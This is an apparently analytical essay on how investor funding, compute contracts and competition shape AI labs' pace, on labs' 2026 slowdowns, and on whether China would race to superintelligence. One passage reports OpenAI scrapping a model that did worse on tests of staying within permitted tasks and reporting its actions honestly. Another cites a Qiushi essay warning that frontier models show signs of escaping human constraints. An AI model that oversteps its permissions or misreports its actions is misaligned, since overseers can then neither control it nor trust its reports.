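The adjusted margins leave out share-based pay, which cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The two revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

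Revenue from customers covered about 97% of Anthropic's operating costs that quarter and a little over 40% of OpenAI's, counting share-based pay as a cost. Both companies have so far been able to operate without profit because investors who expect profit later have funded them. Anthropic now needs those investors less than it did, at least for its day-to-day costs.

Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. The $895.4 billion does not include another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

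Companies sign contracts on this scale because they expect each round of spending to pay for the next. Investors and lenders pay for chips and data centres, which let a company run more experiments, train better models and serve more customers. Better models bring in more revenue, and investors who see revenue growing are willing to pay for more compute. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in one quarter as demand for its newer models and business products picked up. The company was by then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

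A rival can interrupt this loop because customers compare models, so a model that was good enough to sell in June may be hard to sell in December, even though it works just as well. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million between the two quarters. OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively, and Nolan suspects that competitors' price cuts were part of the reason.

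A good part of the cost comes from keeping up with competitors. Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals but gave it chips immediately. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, an expense that a research project without customers wouldn't have. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the remaining $5 billion paid for experiments, and only a minor part went on the final training runs of the models OpenAI released.

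Training a frontier model has a minimum cost that is fixed for now, probably in the billions of dollars. Spending in the hundreds of billions seems to depend on what competitors spend. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so a developer willing to be a year behind could reach the same capability for much less.

### Who else could pay

At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together cost about $160 billion a year to run. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, including about $1 trillion on defence and $200 billion on research and development. It could pay for both companies by raising its total spending by a little over 2%. Anthropic owes $70 billion over the next 12 months, which is little more than half of what the Manhattan Project would cost today at its peak share of GDP.

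Existing science budgets couldn't cover $70 billion. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which runs most of the big American laboratories for physics and computing, gets a little over $8 billion a year. The European Union's entire budget is about €190 billion, and the project would take nearly a third of it. Switzerland or Portugal couldn't pay for a frontier project alone at any tax rate their voters would accept.

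Public efforts so far have been tiny by comparison. In 2022, more than 1,000 researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which covers more than 1,000 languages. They published its weights, training code and a full account of its data, which the leading companies don't do. Apertus was useful to researchers and to speakers of neglected languages, but well behind the best commercial models. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 European institutions and companies, has a budget of €37.4 million for a family of open models, which is less than six hours' worth of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year.

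These projects had too little money to attempt a frontier model, so they aren't evidence that public money can't buy one. The United Arab Emirates spent more, and in September 2023 its state-funded Falcon 180B was among the strongest open models, but it fell behind within months. A government that wanted to keep a public project at the frontier would have to keep spending, as the companies do.

The United States has the money to develop frontier AI publicly but has spent it on applying AI to science. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on them, aiming to double the productivity of American science within ten years. That December, it announced about $320 million of early funding and agreements with 24 companies, including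 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The mission's most visible early results were these partnerships and plans for new supercomputers. It relies on investor-funded companies for the most capable general models.

AI development has other sources of money too. Google pays for its AI out of advertising and cloud revenue. At the start of 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, planned to invest $175 billion to $185 billion that year, much of it in AI. DeepSeek built its early models with money from its founder's hedge fund. State funds also invest in AI companies, though they seek a return like other investors. Abu Dhabi's MGX has put money into OpenAI, and sovereign funds from Singapore and Qatar have put money into Anthropic.

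The richest governments could therefore pay for AI development without investors, but have chosen not to. Small countries, and companies whose governments won't pay, have almost no alternative to investors. Companies have already reserved much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so even a well-funded public project that started in 2027 would have to outbid them, wait, or take over their contracts.

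Public money wouldn't necessarily make development slower. The congressional commission that wanted to fund a crash programme aimed to reach AGI first. A legislature that votes on a budget every year may also be as impatient for results as shareholders are.

### Structures meant to limit profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk and others. It received only about $130 million in donations and concluded that charity couldn't pay for the compute it wanted. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. This limit was generous for an ordinary business but would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had built AGI and captured a large part of the world economy.

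The clearest case of investors getting a limit on profit removed is OpenAI, which dropped its cap because it needed more money. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company didn't restructure within two years. A year later OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The restructuring ended the caps and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares.

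The OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint the company's board. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, directors deciding on safety and security must consider only the company's mission and disregard shareholders' returns. OpenAI therefore can't truthfully say that its duty to investors forbids it to slow down for safety, but it does have to keep them willing to invest. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it could cover a year of operating losses at the recent rate by selling new shares worth about 3.5% of the company, but it would have to sell a larger stake if investors valued it at less.

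The need for revenue has also changed what OpenAI is willing to do. Landymore recalls that Altman once called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a last resort, but OpenAI introduced it in February 2026. By August the advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year, about 2% of the company's annualised revenue.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it began, and its founders have kept more control. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Even a large group of shareholders therefore couldn't remove Anthropic's leaders for slowing down.

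Shareholders could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would hurt employees who own stock. But the compute contracts are probably a stronger constraint. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it would bring in about $68 billion over the next year, slightly less than the $70 billion of commitments due then. It would also have to pay its staff. Anthropic chose to sign those contracts, but they will be hard to get out of. The payments would still be due if every AI company slowed down together, although Anthropic could use some of the compute to serve existing models.

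Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 to avoid commercial pressure. They announced that the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors gave it about $3 billion within a year, at a valuation that reached $32 billion. So a company can raise a lot of money without a product, at least if its founder has Sutskever's reputation.

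Three billion dollars is not much money by the standards of frontier AI companies, though. It would have covered about 16 days of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026. Sutskever has argued that the gap is smaller than it looks, since the larger companies spend so much on products and customers. He also began to doubt the plan. In November 2025 he said the company might release something earlier, partly because development could take longer than he had hoped and partly because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. Without customers, the company has no product launches to rush, but its investors still expect it to build superintelligence before the money runs out.

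### When competition won

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic's decision delayed the race by a few months at most, and it lost the company the chance to be first with a popular chatbot.

Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, in response to ChatGPT, over the objections of employees who had tested it. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google didn't need new investors to pay for either model. It was afraid of losing users, and perhaps its search business, to a competitor. Patient money would therefore remove only some of the pressure on a company that could still lose customers.

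OpenAI shortened its safety testing more than once. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of newer models got only days, whereas one tester of GPT-4 got six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, which may be partly true, since automated tests run quickly, but a week is too short to follow up a strange result.

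Written promises have weakened in the same way. That April OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had done more than any other company to make such promises normal, but in February 2026 it dropped the central promise of its 2023 safety policy, which was to stop training more capable models if it couldn't show in advance that its safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, used the same reasoning as the shopkeepers when he told TIME that it made little sense to be bound alone while competitors went ahead.

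### What the companies asked for in September 2026

The calls to slow down began on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that many colleagues shared the fear and that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. That Friday, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable and that the industry "cannot let egos or incentives for profit or anything else get in the way". Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports these statements. Altman had also told his staff that OpenAI might slow down its most advanced work, possibly together with other labs, but that it was unclear whether they would all agree.

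The next day, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

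Anthropic offered to be monitored even if no other developer was, but it wanted other developers to slow down too before it did so. Amodei's reasons were partly commercial. He said coordination would let companies take the time they needed "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. He also said commercial incentives make AI more dangerous.

Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI business, replied that "Dario is right". Altman also agreed, but by slowing down he meant progress that was still rapid, though slower than it could be (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). He went further than Amodei on acting alone. According to Constantin (2026, *Sam Altman*), OpenAI would not wait for Congress or for an exemption from competition law, and was already writing safety cases before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly. Altman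 accepted that the change would have a cost but thought it would be worth it (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*).

Critics questioned why the companies needed anybody's agreement. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, told the two men to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said they could simply slow down if their unreleased models were frightening. Vice President JD Vance made a similar point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by contrast, Karpf (2026) objected to the companies policing themselves, because he agreed with them that a race for market share and investors' cash is dangerous. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, while preparing to sell its shares.

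It is reasonable to suspect that Amodei's proposal is self-interested, since a leader has the most to gain from a rule that keeps everyone in place. But in some of the game models, the leader has the strongest reason to slow down even if it cares only about itself, so self-interest doesn't make the proposal insincere. OpenAI also agreed, although it earned less.

### What holding back cost

On September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).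 OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, an ability that business customers pay for but that also makes such faults dangerous.

OpenAI appears to have decided alone to scrap Astra 6.1. No law required it, and no competitor promised to hold anything back in return. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but finds it worrying that the decision was left to a private company. A different management, or the same one in a worse quarter, could have released the model.

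The sacrifice was also fairly small. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two cheaper models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so it had new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The missing model might explain some of that pause in growth, but lower prices and strong competition could explain it just as well.

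Investors stayed with OpenAI when it slowed development. It had paused training for two weeks by August, stopped work on its most capable models again in September and then shelved a flagship product, but in November it was still raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Some of its staff, however, have privately doubted its commitment to safety since it fired three safety researchers for what it called improper sharing of information with outside organisations, according to 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*.

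Anthropic took an arguably more expensive step when it delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Shelving a product costs a company revenue but needn't slow its research, since staff can keep using the model. The training delay and the 14-day wait slow the development of more capable models, which is what people afraid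 of superintelligence worry about most.

Anthropic could afford a delay. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If the delay had prevented another rise of that size for one quarter, the loss would have been less than 4% of the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had available in cash, short-term investments and credit. The larger risk is that a competitor uses the delay to get ahead and keeps the customers it wins.

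In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic should nevertheless stay in front. He describes a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company makes others copy its safety practices because good researchers and customers prefer them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then almost always take an interest in it. He concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field, and says that the method still works to some extent, though less well, for a company that isn't leading.

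That concession weakens the case for speed. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pulls its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that this is a bad trade if the best safety practices are still inadequate. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. If a company in second place can also set a good example, Anthropic may prefer to stay first, but its mission doesn't strictly require it.

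So the need for investors' money doesn't always force companies to move fast. The leaders of both companies have legal discretion to slow down, and in the autumn of 2026 both did so for weeks without losing their funding. Sacks was right that they need nobody's permission for a short delay, and a company that refuses one is making a choice. During a year's delay, however, customers would move to better models, and Anthropic would still owe payments under its contracts. Whether a company could sustain a delay that long depends on what its competitors do, and no company has yet tested how much longer than six weeks it could wait.

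## Whether China would race regardless

The US government could order every American AI company to slow down, but it has no such power over Chinese ones. Opponents of a slowdown therefore often say that China would race anyway. That answer tends to run four claims together:

1. China wants to lead the world in AI.
2. China is racing to build superintelligence.
3. China would carry on at full speed even if the United States slowed down.
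4. China could get there first.

A country can want to lead in AI for the same reasons it wants to lead in electric cars, such as jobs and exports, without considering superintelligence. It can also be racing only because its rival is. The dilemma holds only if China would carry on at full speed even if the United States slowed down. How much the United States would risk by slowing down to find out depends on whether China could reach superintelligence first.

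Without an American rival, China would hardly be racing in the strict sense. It would certainly keep developing AI, because its workforce is shrinking and it has many factories to automate. Nobody knows whether it would go on to pursue superintelligence, or how carefully it would do so.

### What the state funds and what the companies want

China clearly wants to lead in AI. In July 2017 the State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in science, industry, public services and government. It aims for adoption of AI agents and devices with built-in AI to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no target for AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but the phrase can mean either AGI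 or general-purpose AI.

State spending also favours chips and applications. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), while the third of the state's big chip funds, set up in May 2024, has nearly six times as much, at 344 billion yuan. Bank of America estimated that the Chinese government might invest $56 billion in AI in 2025, and the big internet companies another $24 billion. Alphabet alone planned to invest more than twice that $80 billion total in 2026. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, though these figures leave out what firms like Alibaba spend from their own profits. China's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's, so a Chinese government that thought superintelligence was near and decisive could afford to spend far more.

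The heads of Chinese AI companies have more ambitious goals than those in the state's plans. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has long said that its goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, the lead developer of Xiaomi's AI model, told officials and investors at a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), regards self-improving AI as a critical path to AGI but also sees new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*).

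Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) collects these remarks in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* and concludes that Chinese companies are beginning to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Wu seems to be an exception, and there may soon be more. In August, *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global, described the world's leading developers as shifting their focus from AGI to superintelligence.

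The claim that China is racing to superintelligence has some support in its companies' statements and very little in its government's funding. The companies also race each other. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. A Chinese slowdown would have to bind all of them, which seems hard, but Beijing has restrained its technology companies before. In November 2020 it halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The next year it limited children to three hours of online games a week. The ambitions of Chinese companies are therefore a weaker guide to what China would do than the ambitions of American companies are to what the United States would do.

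### How far behind China is

China's main handicap is chips. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced ones to China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that America had about ten times as much AI compute as China, and thought this gave it a lead of one to two years.

Most 2026 estimates of the American lead are shorter. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on a set of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own technical paper gave a more favourable estimate, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* finds broadly consistent with other estimates. The smallest figure comes from the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. In September, Volz and Metz (2026) summarised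 the general view among Western experts in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow.

| Estimate | When (2026) | US lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | about 8 |
| DeepSeek's own | April | 3 to 6 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Spring | about 7 |
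| Asia Society | Spring | 2 to 3 |
| Volz and Metz | September | about 6 |
| Ahmed | November | up to 9 |

Some analysts compare scores instead of dates. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6% behind US models in June 2026, a record low, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because scores converge when the best models approach full marks on a test, even if one country reached that level half a year earlier.

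The biggest shock came in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. This was probably an overstatement, because Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship the month before. Chinese companies also tend to release their best models quickly, while American companies often use theirs internally first, so comparisons of public models may understate the American lead.

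Most of these estimates put China three to nine months behind the United States. DW, the German broadcaster, notes that China was once up to five years behind and caught up more cheaply by building dozens of open models on "good enough" technology. With the gap this small, China could come first if American developers stopped for a year and Chinese ones didn't.

Some of China's progress comes from distillation, which here means training Chinese models on the outputs of stronger American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported.

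Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do distil their own models, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones, and the thousands of fraudulent accounts would have been unnecessary if the companies had allowed the practice. Reuters reported in November, citing an unnamed US official, that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

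If the American official is right, China's AI progress depends a good deal on America's. Developers who learn from a stronger model can get close to it cheaply, but once they catch up they have nothing left to copy. A slowdown in America would then slow China too, but only after Chinese companies had learned what they could from existing American models.

### Two readings of China's conduct

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the most careful case that China isn't racing to superintelligence, or at least not yet. They find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. China also doesn't talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They point out that even Washington doesn't consistently act as if it were in a race,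 since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China.

Rendall and colleagues think the story of a race comes mostly from America. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, who concluded that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examine technology figures as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues draw on this work to argue that some Americans sincerely believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat. They compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain from confrontation exaggerated foreign dangers.

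The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who, in an essay against safety regulation, called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI. Scale AI sold data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon, so it stood to profit from the race Wang was lobbying Washington to win, though that doesn't make him wrong. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the China analyst Paul Triolo, adds that most Washington think tanks have also adopted the idea of a race with a single winner, which suggests that the belief no longer depends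 on the companies.

Rendall and colleagues fear that American leaders could create a race by repeatedly announcing one, because China may feel compelled to join. They would prefer the United States to share what it learns about alignment, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

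However, the articles they cite as evidence that China isn't racing date from April 2026 or earlier, before Kimi K3 and some of the talk about self-improving models. A secret programme to build superintelligence would also be hard to detect, at least for a while. They may still be right about the government, but the "yet" in their conclusion matters more than it did a year earlier.

Other analysts think a race is already under way. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Volz and Metz write that both countries see the contest as decisive for military, technological and economic power. People who hold this view point to the Chinese investment described above, which is much smaller than America's but much larger than any other country's. They also point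 to how China's leaders responded to DeepSeek's success. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day in January 2025 when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and President Xi Jinping invited him to a meeting of leading businesspeople a month later. That April, Xi told the Politburo to use a "whole-of-nation" system to make China self-reliant in AI, a term Chinese leaders also use for projects like nuclear weapons and space flight.

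They also distrust Chinese promises. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. The thefts declined for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Xi also said that month that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but China later put missiles there.

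This is good evidence that China wants power and that a promise alone from its leaders gives little assurance, but it doesn't show that China would race alone. In the same April speech Xi stressed practical applications, and any government might want self-reliance after a rival cut off its chips. The broken promises are relevant to whether China would obey a treaty, which is a different question from what it would do if the United States slowed down.

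China's record on agreements is also more mixed than these examples suggest. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, were rising. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Once outsiders had detected the emissions, the Chinese government, which had signed the ban, cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

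### The *Qiushi* essay and the planned laws

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay on the challenges of global AI governance, signed Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country could handle such risks alone. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

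The passage is only a sentence or two in a long essay, and comes after discussion of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay calls for red lines and human control of AI, but also for enough room for industry to innovate, and it doesn't propose slowing down. It attacks "certain countries" for their export controls and exclusive clubs, and recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It ends by comparing AI to a swift horse that China should learn to ride.

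The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion", the key phrase, can also mean a burst of intelligence in a looser sense, and some Chinese readers took it that way. Readers may also take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. But *Qiushi*'s website republished the opening on November 27, keeping the warning and leaving out the attack on export controls, so an editor is very unlikely to have let the warning through by mistake.

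Signs of official concern predate the essay. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that discussed losing control of AI. A year later, as Anthropic's researchers were warning of extinction, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

New laws would be more persuasive. 凤凰网 reported that on November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. It is unclear how much this will matter. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. China's existing rules for generative AI mostly cover services offered to the public and leave companies free to train any model. The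 planned standards could also cover training, but the announcement didn't include a limit on how capable a model may become.

The essay and the legislative plans weaken the claim that China's leaders are indifferent to the danger. In terms of the trust dilemma, they suggest that Beijing may see disaster as a worse outcome than American officials often assume it does. But they don't show what Beijing would give up to avoid disaster. Heads of American AI companies have signed warnings about extinction and then carried on developing the technology.

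### What China did when the United States moved

China's past reactions are better evidence than declarations. If China would race regardless, its effort should depend little on what Americans do, but several of its largest steps followed foreign ones.

| Foreign event | What followed in China |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the best human players of Go, 2016 and 2017 | The State Council publishes its plan to lead in AI by 2030, in July 2017 |
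| The US bars sales of advanced chips, October 2022 | The state sets up its largest chip fund so far, in May 2024 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | Baidu presents a rival in March 2023, and dozens of companies follow |
| OpenAI previews o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, September 2024 | DeepSeek previews a similar model in November and releases R1 in January 2025 |

This pattern is suggestive, but some of these steps would have come anyway. China set up its first big chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls, and its officials were working on AI policy before AlphaGo. Chinese developers also don't always wait for American ones. Chow presents their interest in self-improvement alongside an Anthropic announcement from June 2026, but Luo gave her speech about self-evolution in March.

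China's response to the chip controls is the hardest evidence to reconcile with racing at all costs. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip somewhat behind the company's best but better than anything China could make in quantity. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, to protect domestic chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would surely have taken every chip it could get. Beijing appears to expect a longer contest, in which building up its own chip industry matters more than getting chips soon.

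According to *Dirty Laundry*, a post in a newsletter about China, Chinese firms spent about a year legally buying hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad, because the US Commerce Department wasn't enforcing its own restriction. The account comes from the analyst Chris McGuire, and the post adds "if all of this is true". These purchases would help explain how the gap between US and Chinese models could shrink while the controls were supposed to be tightening. The Asia Society estimates that it fell from 12 to 14 months to two or three months over that period. If the controls now have fewer loopholes, Ahmed's warning that Chinese models could fall behind by nine months is less surprising.

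China has tolerated being far behind in a dangerous technology before. For more than half a century after its first nuclear test in 1964, it kept at most a few hundred warheads, while the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands. Since about 2020 it has been expanding its arsenal quickly, to more than 600 warheads. Chinese strategists partly blame American missile defences, which they fear could stop a small retaliatory strike. On that account, China built more when it thought the United States might become able to disarm it, and many people expect superintelligence to give a country that ability.

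The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a related argument in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* (2024). Gwern holds that only the United States was racing, so it would probably win, and then asks what it would do next. In Gwern's view, an American AGI would show everyone that AGI was possible and reveal much of how to build it. Xi would realise his mistake, declare a national emergency and start racing, helped by copying and theft. The United States would have a year or two at most before China caught up.

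Gwern asks enthusiasts what they would do in that year. They could sabotage or bomb Chinese projects, share AGI with China, or enjoy a year of fast growth and then face the rival they had created. He thinks governments would shrink from the drastic options, and that asking the AGI for ideas isn't a serious plan.

Events since then have supported half of his argument. Chinese companies followed quickly once others had shown the way, even faster than he allowed for. But in late 2026 it is harder to say that only one side is racing, at least among companies. An obvious reply is that AGI might be decisive within a year, in which case the winner wouldn't need a longer lead. Anyone who makes that reply has to explain why China would do nothing while the United States built it.

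If China is following American AI developers, as Gwern argues, American restraint would probably slow it down, because there would be less to follow. But Chinese developers have already learned from American work that large language models can reason, write software and help with AI research, and they have a fair idea how to train them. If American companies stopped tomorrow, China could probably reach today's frontier in about six months without inventing much. To go further, it would have to lead the research and fund it itself, with fewer chips, and no one has seen what it does in that position.

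The American delays of autumn 2026 didn't test whether China would slow down too, because they lasted only weeks and lab leaders announced most of them as temporary. To find out, the United States would have to slow down for longer or ask China. Trump and Xi did discuss shared guardrails that November. The claim that China would race regardless is still a guess, and China's past conduct suggests that its effort is at least partly a response to America's.

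### How much of the lead safety would use up

The United States could also make AI safer without stopping its development. Alexander argues that the safety rules under discussion would barely reduce its lead over China. The main bills in 2025 would have made the largest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

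He estimates that the testing might cost OpenAI $25 million, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more it would spend to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would be a bigger burden than the testing itself, and suggested 1% for everything. He adds another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expects to be demanded next. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best without these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

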